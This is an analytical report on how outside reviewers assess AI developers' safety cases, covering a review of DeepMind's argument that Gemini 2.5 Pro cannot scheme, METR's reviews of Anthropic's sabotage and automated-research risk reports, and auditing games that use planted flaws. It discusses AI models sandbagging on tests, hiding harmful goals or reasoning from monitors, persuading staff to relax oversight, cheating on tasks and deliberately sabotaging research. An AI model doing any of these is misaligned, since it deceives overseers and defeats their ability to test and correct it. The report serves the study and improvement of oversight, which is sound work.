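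No company met any of the other seven criteria. None of them published an example question, fully described its elicitation, or specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The last two omissions are serious for anyone judging a test that found no problems, because they cannot estimate how likely the test was to detect a problem without knowing how hard the testers tried.

All three reports came out before STREAM, and the companies have released newer models since, so these scores are a poor guide to current practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers some later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It compares what eight developers reported about elicitation with the EU Code's requirements, and notes details such as flexible limits on how much text a model could produce in cyber tests. It too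 relies on the companies' own accounts, which may not match what they did.

A gap in a report does not show that the work was bad. The reviewer is like a toxicologist who has only a study's abstract and must rate the study "not assignable". She should ask for the missing details and give no credit for them until they arrive, because otherwise a developer could do better by leaving out a weakness than by admitting it.

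### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes how a team of six tried to judge a whole AI safety case almost entirely from public documents. Each member spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months for the team. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the team began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The team used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield co-wrote the paper, so its favourable view of the method is not independent.

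DeepMind's safety case concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro and had two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and how people are using it, and being able to act on that knowledge.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supported the first branch with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

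If the first branch is right, and severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, the argument has some margin for error. A reader who is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth, and separately 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness, should be 96% confident that it lacks at least one. But if either ability alone is enough for severe harm, the model must lack both, and the reader should be only 64% confident of that. The case therefore depends heavily on the first branch, which tests of the model cannot support.

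The reviewers thought either ability might be enough. A stealthy model could find the information it needs in its instructions even if it had no situational awareness, and a model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. They recommended that DeepMind change the argument to rely on the model lacking both abilities.

### How the reviewers worked

The team went through the case in this order:

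1. They read about safety cases and Assurance 2.0, since some of them had never worked on a safety case.
2. Each of them read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down concerns.
3. They examined the scope and purpose of the case and checked its logic.
4. They drew up a model of the system that the case was about.
5. They brainstormed ways the system could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail.
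6. In parallel, some weighed the test evidence while others looked for counter-examples and checked the research that DeepMind had cited.
7. They wrote counter-cases.

The reviewers first read the case separately to prevent groupthink, which also turned out to be very productive. By the time they pooled their first impressions, they had already noticed many of the problems that the later steps developed, and those with more experience of AI testing and safety engineering had noticed more. The reviewers add that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before continuing. A regulator with few staff could have several experienced people read a new case separately, then return it if they found a basic gap, before anyone spent months on the evidence.

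Most of the basic gaps were in the definitions. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", and in other work the company had written that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers answered that nobody can check a claim about severe harm until somebody defines it. They defined it themselves as roughly $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

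Some readers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it released the model or had written it as research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use at DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees, although other readers have taken the claim to include Google.

The case also covered only the model's immediate successors, for four months. The review came out after that period had ended, so it could not have affected the decision the case might have supported.

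DeepMind's top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", but its argument covered only harm through scheming. The reviewers described an engineer who gives an AI coding agent too much access. The agent makes a faulty change, a colleague approves it, and cloud services fail for hospitals and airlines. The agent needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause this harm. This is a good objection to the claim as worded, but it hardly affects the narrower claim about scheming, and DeepMind could answer it by rewriting one sentence.

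The reviewers modelled the system as having 11 components, including the software that assembles the model's instructions, its memory, its tools and the people who supervise it. By their account, DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model itself. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could gradually build up an awareness of its situation that the model did not show in a single test.

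### Weighing the tests

The reviewers weighed DeepMind's results using the reasoning behind a likelihood ratio, but they reported no numbers because they thought that the probabilities would be too subjective, that the tests overlapped, and that the main disagreements were about what the tests measured. They used five categories instead: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

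They asked three questions about each set of tests: whether the tasks reflect the ability in question (proxy validity), whether the model really did badly on them (benchmark performance), and whether doing badly on them shows that the model lacks the ability that would matter in real use (transfer).

| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
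| Benchmark performance | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| Transfer | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support. One required the model to do something subversive and then hide the evidence, and the other required it to get forbidden content past a monitoring system. A very stealthy model should have done better on both. The other three tests were less informative. For example, a model could fail the longest one because it plans badly, and another measured persuasion more than stealth.

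Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness required the model to realise that it could not finish a task without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model might also fail those nine because it gives up easily or uses software tools poorly, regardless of its situational awareness.

The evidence therefore gives moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but weak support to the claims needed for a decision about its use. This case illustrates Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction between something measured and something useful.

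The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles. But they wrote that its outputs were "not directly useful", and they recommend it only if time permits. By that stage the team had found unresolved defeaters in the argument, so no grade could have made the case succeed, and for the same reason they did not try to estimate overall confidence in it. A grade of "weak" also helps a developer less than being told that nine of its tests repeat one puzzle. Two people's experience with one case is limited evidence, but it suggests that a regulator should require reasons for each grade and should not spend long grading a case whose argument has already failed.

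### Counter-examples and counter-cases

In its claim about stealth, DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and therefore that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind described its evidence for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

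The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, so it is weaker evidence than they suggest. CrowdStrike is the better example. Its faulty update was an accident, but a saboteur could have submitted the same update and let everyone think it was a mistake. A defender of DeepMind could reply that the people who approved the update might have noticed sabotage. Avoiding their notice would take some stealth, though probably much less than the most skilled humans have.

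The reviewers also checked the research that DeepMind cited as expert consensus on situational awareness. The research supported the claim that a model needs some awareness to scheme deliberately, but not the claim that "basic" awareness is the right threshold. One of the cited papers discusses ways AI can go wrong without any situational awareness.

The team then wrote three counter-cases. In each, it argued that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

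The first counter-case is that DeepMind acknowledged its model might have been sandbagging on the tests but, according to the reviewers, took no measures against it. Sandbagging is a particular problem here because a model that was stealthy and aware of its situation would be unusually good at hiding both abilities in a test. DeepMind would have needed a method that works on such a model, like examining its internal workings or training a copy to do the tasks.

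The reviewers also argue, as people have in aviation, that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates needed for systems that could cause severe harm. That may be true, but it would defeat any inability case that relies mainly on tests, so a regulator can learn little from it about the quality of this one.

The second concerns human oversight, which DeepMind assumed would work at least as well on AI as on employees. The paper did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in, or who could shut the model down. AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can check, and many copies of one model can share a flaw. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected.

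The third is that tests of the product cannot justify a high-stakes decision by themselves, a position familiar from the argument over process and product in aviation software. The reviewers name four things that a developer also has to show:

- It controls changes to the model, so that the version in use is the version that the testers tested.
- Its testing software works, and the model has not tampered with it.
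- Its managers will keep up oversight when that costs money.
- Its staff are competent and can report problems without fear.

They consider a failure in any one of these enough to undermine confidence in the case. That is convincing for the first two, because a clean result from the wrong version or from broken software is not evidence of safety. The other two matter less to what a test result proves, since a company with a poor safety culture can still run a good test, though one would want more outside checking of it. They matter more to DeepMind's assumption about oversight, which holds only as long as the company keeps paying for oversight.

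The reviewers praised the paper's clear argument and thoughtful tests, and the decision to make the tests public. They said that its shortcomings reflected the state of the field, and that DeepMind had been unusually open about weaknesses in its own case. DeepMind had already named ten of the 20 defeaters the reviewers listed. The reviewers applied the standards for deciding whether to use a model, which may be stricter than those DeepMind had in mind for a research paper.

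Other companies avoided this kind of criticism partly by publishing less. The reviewers worried that their work might discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all. A regulator can reduce that risk by requiring the same documents from every developer.

### What documents cannot show

The reviewers also looked for the records that usually accompany a safety case in other industries, such as a log of hazards and targets for reducing each risk. DeepMind had not published any, and the reviewers could not tell whether they existed. Reviewers who rely on published documents often cannot tell whether a developer skipped a piece of work or did it without publishing it.

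Gaps in published documents are worse when the developer has a reason to leave something out. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They also report that AI companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to get a better score on a general benchmark, and they fear that something similar could happen with safety tests. A reader cannot tell from the published results whether the developer left out a test that went badly.

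Discarded runs have a similar effect. In the earlier example, a clean result from the two-month test, with its 90% detection rate, left a 1.2% chance that the model was dangerous. Suppose the company ran the whole test five times and published only a clean run. The published report would look the same as if the company had run the test once. If the errors in each run are independent, a dangerous model has a 41% chance of at least one clean run in five, and a safe model is almost certain to have one. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 9.5 to 2.4, and the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 4.4%.

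This can happen even if the company is honest. Software for testing AI often has bugs, and testers have to discard the runs those bugs spoil. But if testers search harder for bugs after an alarming result than after a reassuring one, they will discard more of the alarming results.

Training choices can be even harder to see. If engineers trained the model on questions like those in the test, or trained it to refuse whatever resembles a test, its score no longer means what a reader would assume. The EU Code requires only a high-level description of the training method and data in the developer's report. It also gives an example of safety training backfiring, where training a model on examples of bad behaviour makes later bad behaviour harder to spot.

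A regulator can learn more from a developer's documents than the public can. Under the European Commission's chapter, the EU's AI Office receives the full report, including all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The public may get only a summary that omits sensitive commercial details.

Five samples are enough to reveal a widespread fault. If the model refused in half of its attempts, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five will show a refusal. If it refused in 5% of them, the chance is only 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the developer still draws them and decides which tests are relevant.

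The best way to make omissions harder is to have the developer commit to its tests before the results exist. The developer could send the regulator a dated list of every test it plans to run, with the scores that would count as alarming, and later account for each planned test and each discarded run. The regulator could then tell whether a planned test had gone unreported, but not whether the developer had privately run other tests before writing the list.

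## Checking a developer's process with inside access

A reviewer who can question a developer's staff and read its unpublished records can ask about work that the developer left out of its report. The evaluator METR has done this in three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion each time, but found the evidence weaker in 2026 than in 2025.

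The October review was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly weaken AI safety research or poison the training data of later models. Anthropic (2025) argued in its pilot report that the risk of sabotage was very low, but not negligible, for its model Claude Opus 4. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, explain that the company avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that the risk was below a level fixed in advance.

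### How METR rates a claim

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates each main claim on three dimensions:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether the company explains its evidence clearly, or leaves ambiguities that it could easily clear up by sharing more.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the company is as confident as it should be.
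- **Agreement:** whether METR thinks the claim has strong support, from the report or from anywhere else.

METR also lists its objections and rates how serious each is. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue makes a claim meaningfully less certain, but METR does not think it affects the conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in any of the three reviews.

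On the first two dimensions, the rating depends on the worst issue METR found. Anthropic's three general claims about Opus 4 did fairly well:

| Claim about Opus 4 | Adequacy of information | Analytical rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks | Sufficient | Non-critical issues | Mostly agree |
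| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next | Sufficient | Non-critical issues | Mostly agree |

Anthropic supported the first claim partly by noting that people could easily trick Opus 4 into following malicious instructions. METR answered that this has almost nothing to do with whether the model can carry out complex tasks, but rated the issue minor because Anthropic had better evidence for the same claim. Another issue, which METR rated significant, was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. Current models might conceivably manage either if the company took no precautions at all.

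Separate ratings for information and rigour help the company see what it has to fix. It may clear up an ambiguity by sending a document, while a gap in the reasoning may need a new experiment. But a company could get good ratings on both while giving a false account of its tests. METR therefore also tried to check whether Anthropic's account was true, using a checklist, requests for data and interviews.

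### The assurance checklist

Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. METR had tried such a checklist that summer when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

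Four of the assumptions, in plain words, were:

- Nobody trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability.
- Nobody has seen the model underperform on purpose, or reason about doing so, at any point in training, and the company was running monitoring that should have caught this.
- Training did not penalise the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning.
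- METR knows about every tool, setting or technique that brings out abilities the model would not otherwise show.

If any of these assumptions were false, that would be a defeater of the company's argument. Through the checklist, the company answers questions that a published report may not address, and it takes a bigger risk by giving a false answer than by leaving something out. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

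Some of the assumptions are too easy to confirm. In the checklist, the company states whether it has any "known reason" to think that the model's reasoning is misleading, and a company that has never looked can truthfully answer no. The item on deliberate underperformance is better because the company also states whether anyone was looking for it. A reviewer could add the same question to every item.

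METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so the public knows METR's questions but little of what it learned. METR used the method again when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, receiving updated answers to the main claims in a questionnaire from an earlier pilot (METR, 2026).

### Requests for data

METR could already see much more than the public could. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft of a critical review by the company's own staff, samples of test data, and permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. METR then asked for more detail on five subjects.

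METR asked about the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, the automated systems that look for misbehaviour. It also asked about an early version of the model that had sometimes played the part of a deceptive AI, probably because it had trained on published transcripts of research into deception. Anthropic supplied evidence on both. When METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it, the company replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage.

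A fourth request was about how much more powerful Opus 4 was than earlier models. This mattered because Anthropic relied partly on the model's similarity to predecessors that had caused no catastrophe. The company shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute, the amount of computation that would produce the same performance if the algorithms had stayed the same. METR could not verify the estimate directly, so it had to take this important figure largely on trust. METR also thought the details about differences between models were the only redacted material that affected its assessment.

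The last request exposed a mistake. Models such as Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers and monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

Suppose a model with dangerous goals would reveal them in its reasoning 90% of the time, and a safe model's reasoning always looks clean. Clean reasoning then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the model being safe. If training has cut the 90% to 30%, the ratio falls to about 1.4. Clean reasoning looks the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to know how the company trained the model.

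Anthropic had answered on the checklist that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the final version, Anthropic concedes that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. It also says there had been "internal miscommunications" on the subject, which came to light only because of METR's questions. The company had moved away from the practice in its newer models, and it says the work with METR sped up some of the changes.

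METR used the corrected answer in its ratings. Two of the three significant issues in its final review are that Opus 4 might hide dangerous motives without ever writing about them, and that it might recognise a test without showing this in its reasoning. METR thought both were unlikely to matter much for a model as limited as Opus 4, but these two issues were the main reason it only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims.

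The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, and a reviewer who read only the checklist would have believed it. Reviewers should therefore give a checklist answer little weight until the company has shown the evidence behind it.

### Interviews with staff

After reading the checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Someone who has read the official answer may repeat it, so agreement from someone who hasn't is better evidence. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published the review, it had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistency between the interview and the checklist.

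One interview is a weak check. If a checklist answer is false and each suitable employee has a 30% chance of knowing this and mentioning it, one interview will miss the problem 70% of the time, and five will miss it about 17% of the time if the employees' knowledge is independent. Interviews should be particularly good at finding miscommunication, because it often means that some employees know something that whoever filled in the checklist does not. They are much worse at finding an error that everyone shares. The results also depend on who volunteers, since people who are worried about their employer may ignore an open call or be the first to answer it.

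These exchanges changed the report considerably. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 had been dropped. METR resolved some of the dropped issues in conversation or in writing, and Anthropic changed the report to address others.

Revising a report with reviewers' help improves it, but makes the final ratings a poor guide to how well the company works without that help. Britain's nuclear inspectors deal with this by rating a submission as the operator formally sent it. METR did something similar in 2026 by publishing separate reviews of the original and revised versions of a report.

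### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR returned a draft review after two weeks, and Anthropic had revised the report by 3 March. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, but it does not mention a checklist or staff interviews in its description of this review process.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible. It has two main criticisms.

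One concern is that Anthropic's alignment assessment, its tests and checks for harmful goals, may not have been sensitive enough. The assessment relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how often the model recognised them or how this changed its behaviour. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. METR found 19 runs on its own tasks in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not tested the two models in the same way.

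Known misses like these suggest that the assessment could have missed other behaviour of similar severity, and METR thought some of the missed behaviour might be worse. But cheating on a task is very different from having a settled plan to cause harm, and an assessment that overlooks cheating could still be good at finding such a plan.

The other criticism is that Anthropic had very little evidence that set an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees, made few predictions that a test could prove wrong, and did not use strong elicitation when it measured the model's ability to conceal its reasoning. METR recommended replacing the survey with stricter tests, which it believed were still feasible.

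As a result, METR rated its agreement with one of Anthropic's four general claims as "uncertain". The claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the alignment assessment. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without major incidents. In a summary of the review, METR (2026) says it would have been less confident without that record.

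METR also marked the issues that Anthropic had resolved by explaining something privately. Some private explanations made an issue less serious without resolving it. For example, Anthropic told METR that its scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of the tasks. Because staff had done a basic check of that 4% by hand and found nothing worse, METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

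In another exchange, Anthropic disclosed faults in an experiment that measured how well the model could do a forbidden side task without attracting attention. The model's true performance was probably lower than the published figure. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but thought unnoticed faults in the company's other experiments were slightly more likely. That seems right, because an error in one test is also evidence about the process that produced the others.

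METR listed eight significant and 15 minor issues with the February version of Anthropic's report. Its second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, dropped two of the significant issues and six of the minor ones. One of the significant issues it dropped was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main possible source of harmful goals, although other stages of training could also produce them. With that issue gone, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the company's claim about its usual training practices. Both main criticisms remained. METR tells readers to use the February review because that one covers the report as METR first received it.

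### A survey of 16 employees

The May review returned to the survey. It covers the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, which assesses the risk that a model could carry out a field's research and development by itself and so help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. Models had become too good at most of the company's tests of autonomous work for those tests to rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey.

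The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. At first, 11 of the 16 employees answered "unlikely", three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely", and four of them changed their answers. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But the fifth person had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this employee "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) says in the summary of its original review that the company had miscounted a missing response as a negative one.

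METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) has several criticisms of the survey itself:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% would have given the same answer.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.
- The survey announced that it was one of the main ways of deciding whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and the main question stood under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
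- METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and they had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work.
- Sixteen people is a small sample.

The lack of an answer lower than "unlikely" is the most damaging of these problems. Even if all 16 employees had answered "unlikely" immediately and without influence, they would have supported only the claim that the chance was below a half, and Anthropic needed to show that it was very low. The missing sixteenth answer matters mainly as evidence about how carefully the company reports its results, since 15 answers of "unlikely" are almost as strong evidence about the model as 16.

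The selective follow-up resembles the testing problem described in the previous section, where testers look harder for bugs after an alarming result than after a reassuring one. Some of the five employees may have misunderstood the question, but some of the other 11 may have too, and nobody followed up with them. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The company could have avoided the doubt by following up with all 16.

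METR also objected to the argument the survey was meant to support. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields, reasoning that a model unable to automate AI research could not automate other dangerous research either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. A model might also speed up AI research enormously while people still chose the direction of the research, so evidence against full automation is not enough to show that the risk is low.

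METR wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. In the second, METR dropped one significant issue because it expected the company to admit that one employee had never directly answered, and a minor issue because it expected the company to add the word "modest" before "scaffolding improvements". Both changes would make the report more accurate, but neither would provide any new evidence about Opus 4.6. A regulator who counts the remaining issues could wrongly conclude that the testing had improved.

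### A verdict on the case and a verdict on the system

METR agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk was very low, but judged the report's evidence "inadequate" to establish this. In judging the company's case, METR assessed whether the report's evidence and reasoning supported its conclusion. To judge the risk from the system itself, METR could use anything it knew, including the results of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating any dangerous field of research. On the original report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

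The virus example shows how both judgements can be right. A clean two-day test left the odds of safety at about 12 to 1. If the reviewer then learns of outside evidence as strong as the two-month test, the odds rise to about 116 to 1, and the chance of danger falls below 1%. She should now think the model is probably safe, but the company's two-day test is as weak as before.

METR agreed with Anthropic in all three reviews, but its opinion of the evidence fell from good enough in October 2025 to inadequate in the May review. A regulator who asks only whether the reviewer agrees with the developer would miss that decline. If a regulator had approved the May report because METR agreed with it, Anthropic would have passed largely because of other people's evidence and would have had little reason to design a better survey for its next model.

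Outside evidence may also arrive too late, because a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of public use to look back on. Outside evidence also supports some claims better than others. If Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's whole job, some of its many users would probably have noticed. They would have been much less likely to notice a harmful goal that the model had not yet had a good chance to act on. Anthropic mentioned this possibility in its 2025 report, but thought it would require implausibly sophisticated reasoning from its models at the time.

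METR's severity scale partly hides the difference between the two verdicts. An issue is critical if it would make METR disagree with the conclusion, and METR's opinion of the conclusion depends on everything METR knows. METR says that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. The same survey could therefore have a significant flaw in May and a critical one in February. A developer that saw only the label might think its survey was closer to adequate than it was.

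The reviewer can avoid this by rating each flaw as if the developer's evidence were the only evidence. She can then give her opinion of the system separately and list the outside evidence she used. The two verdicts can also differ in the opposite direction. If the virologists test a model well for two months and an outside researcher later finds a prompt that gets it through every step, the company made a good case at the time for a claim that turned out to be false.

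### What inside access did not settle

When METR published the first of these reviews, it said it had assumed good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. A dishonest company could confirm every item on the checklist, send only the data that looked good and steer METR towards loyal employees. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic did this, and the company had little reason to, since its own policy did not require the 2025 report.

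A regulator could make such gaming harder by choosing the interviewees itself, drawing its own samples from the company's records and penalising false answers. METR could not do any of these without Anthropic's agreement. OpenAI's embedded assessors and METR's November 2026 work with internal data at Anthropic are later attempts at closer access.

METR also pointed out that in these reviews it criticised the developer's argument rather than building its own. It could therefore miss a danger that Anthropic had never considered. Early in 2026 it tried a broader approach in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessing the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results. METR also did not look deeply into whether AI research gives early warning for other fields, because it lacked knowledge of subjects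 such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

Anthropic checked all three reviews before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, mainly to protect confidential information. This check removed nothing from the October or May reviews. In the March review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. But Anthropic could also have blocked publication of either 2026 review, and METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

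Both organisations expect these methods to become less useful as models improve. METR said it had yet to see a rigorous long-term plan for dealing with sabotage, and current techniques seemed insufficient for models able to undermine tests and safeguards. Anthropic expected that models might fairly soon be able to undermine many of the assessments it had used. METR also thought that Anthropic's success in finding problems planted in test models did little to show that it would catch subtler problems.

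Even an honest developer can't tell a reviewer about a mistake it hasn't noticed. After the 2025 correction, Anthropic twice more accidentally exposed its models' chain of thought (CoT), their written reasoning, to the training signal, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. One of these errors affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It also affected Opus 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. If nobody at Anthropic knew of it when METR asked about Opus 4.6, no checklist or interview could have revealed it.

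Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, adds that Anthropic relied little on written reasoning in its risk reports and probably takes more care over the parts of its process that matter more to those reports. It also thinks someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random samples of what the training system scored. If 8% of episodes were affected, a sample of that size would almost certainly have included at least one of them. But the other error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same sample would have had less than a 1% chance of including it.

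## Testing a developer's process on planted problems

A reviewer can measure how often a developer's testers miss flaws by giving them models with known hidden flaws. She mixes these with sound models, removes the labels and counts how many flaws the testers find. The share they find estimates the detection rate, which was only a guess in the virus example. Because she knows which models are flawed, the count doesn't depend on the developer's account of its methods or on whether its staff have noticed their own mistakes.

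### Proficiency testing in medical laboratories

Medical laboratories in the United States must take tests of this kind, known as proficiency tests, for a list of common analyses. *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral*, a guide from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees the laboratories, explains the procedure. A government-approved programme sends samples, usually three times a year, and compares the laboratory's results with the accepted answers. The laboratory must test the samples as it would a patient's, with the same staff, equipment and number of repeats. Late results score zero, and a typing error counts as a wrong answer.

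*Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, in the online federal code (eCFR), normally requires at least five samples in each round. Programmes must vary the contents over time, and in some fields they must include a few samples with nothing to find. False alarms also lower the score. A laboratory that correctly reports the one harmful bacterium in a sample, but also reports another that isn't there, scores 50% for that sample.

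The pass mark is usually 80%, but 100% for blood typing, according to eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories*. A laboratory that fails must find the cause, correct it, and look back for patients whose results the same fault may have affected. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, CMS can impose sanctions. The first time this happens, CMS may order training or technical help instead, except in three cases listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*: patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory hasn't shown that it has dealt with the problem, or it has a poor record. A laboratory that keeps failing may have to stop doing that test until it has explained what went wrong and passed two rounds in a row.

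A laboratory could cheat by sending the sample to another laboratory and copying the answer. A laboratory that sends such a sample out for any reason may lose its certificate, and its director may lose the right to run any laboratory for two years.

People who read Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer, take a test every year, and the rules allow the examiners to arrive unannounced. The usual test has ten slides. A correct answer earns 10 points, calling a cancer normal loses 5, and the pass mark is 90%. Someone who gets nine slides right fails with 85% if the mistake was calling a cancer normal, but passes if it was calling a healthy slide cancer.

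Laboratories know which of the mailed samples are tests, so their staff can take extra care despite the rules. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass, because it shows that they did badly even when they were trying. Each round also has only five samples, so a laboratory that gets 60% of samples right would still pass about a third of its rounds, and CMS needs several rounds to judge it.

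### Auditing games

Marks and colleagues proposed a similar test for AI, called an auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trains a model to have a flaw, and auditors who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. In their game, the model had a goal it had learned to keep secret. Human auditors could find the goal, and METR notes that access to the model's training data particularly helped. A reviewer should therefore expect a lower detection rate from auditors who can't search that data.

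People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are few expert auditors to recruit. AI auditors can start afresh as often as anyone likes. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a 2025 project by Bricken and colleagues, who built three AI agents for this work and tested each on a different task:

- An investigator played the game from Marks and colleagues and found the hidden goal in 13% of its attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.
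- Another agent wrote tests for a behaviour that the researchers had named. In 88% of runs, its test correctly told models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to read through many transcripts to spot them.

The researchers had also used the Marks game while developing the investigator, so the investigator's score on it may be too high. A commenter on the post pointed out that the agents missed two of the more dangerous behaviours (deliberately poor research and code written just to pass the tests). If the agents tend to miss the more dangerous behaviours, their average detection rate overstates how well they catch the problems that matter most.

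In January 2026 Anthropic ran a blind test of the audit it carries out before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes training three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and adding two versions without that training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour. One researcher, who does the same job in real audits, then had two hours to judge all five models and got them all right.

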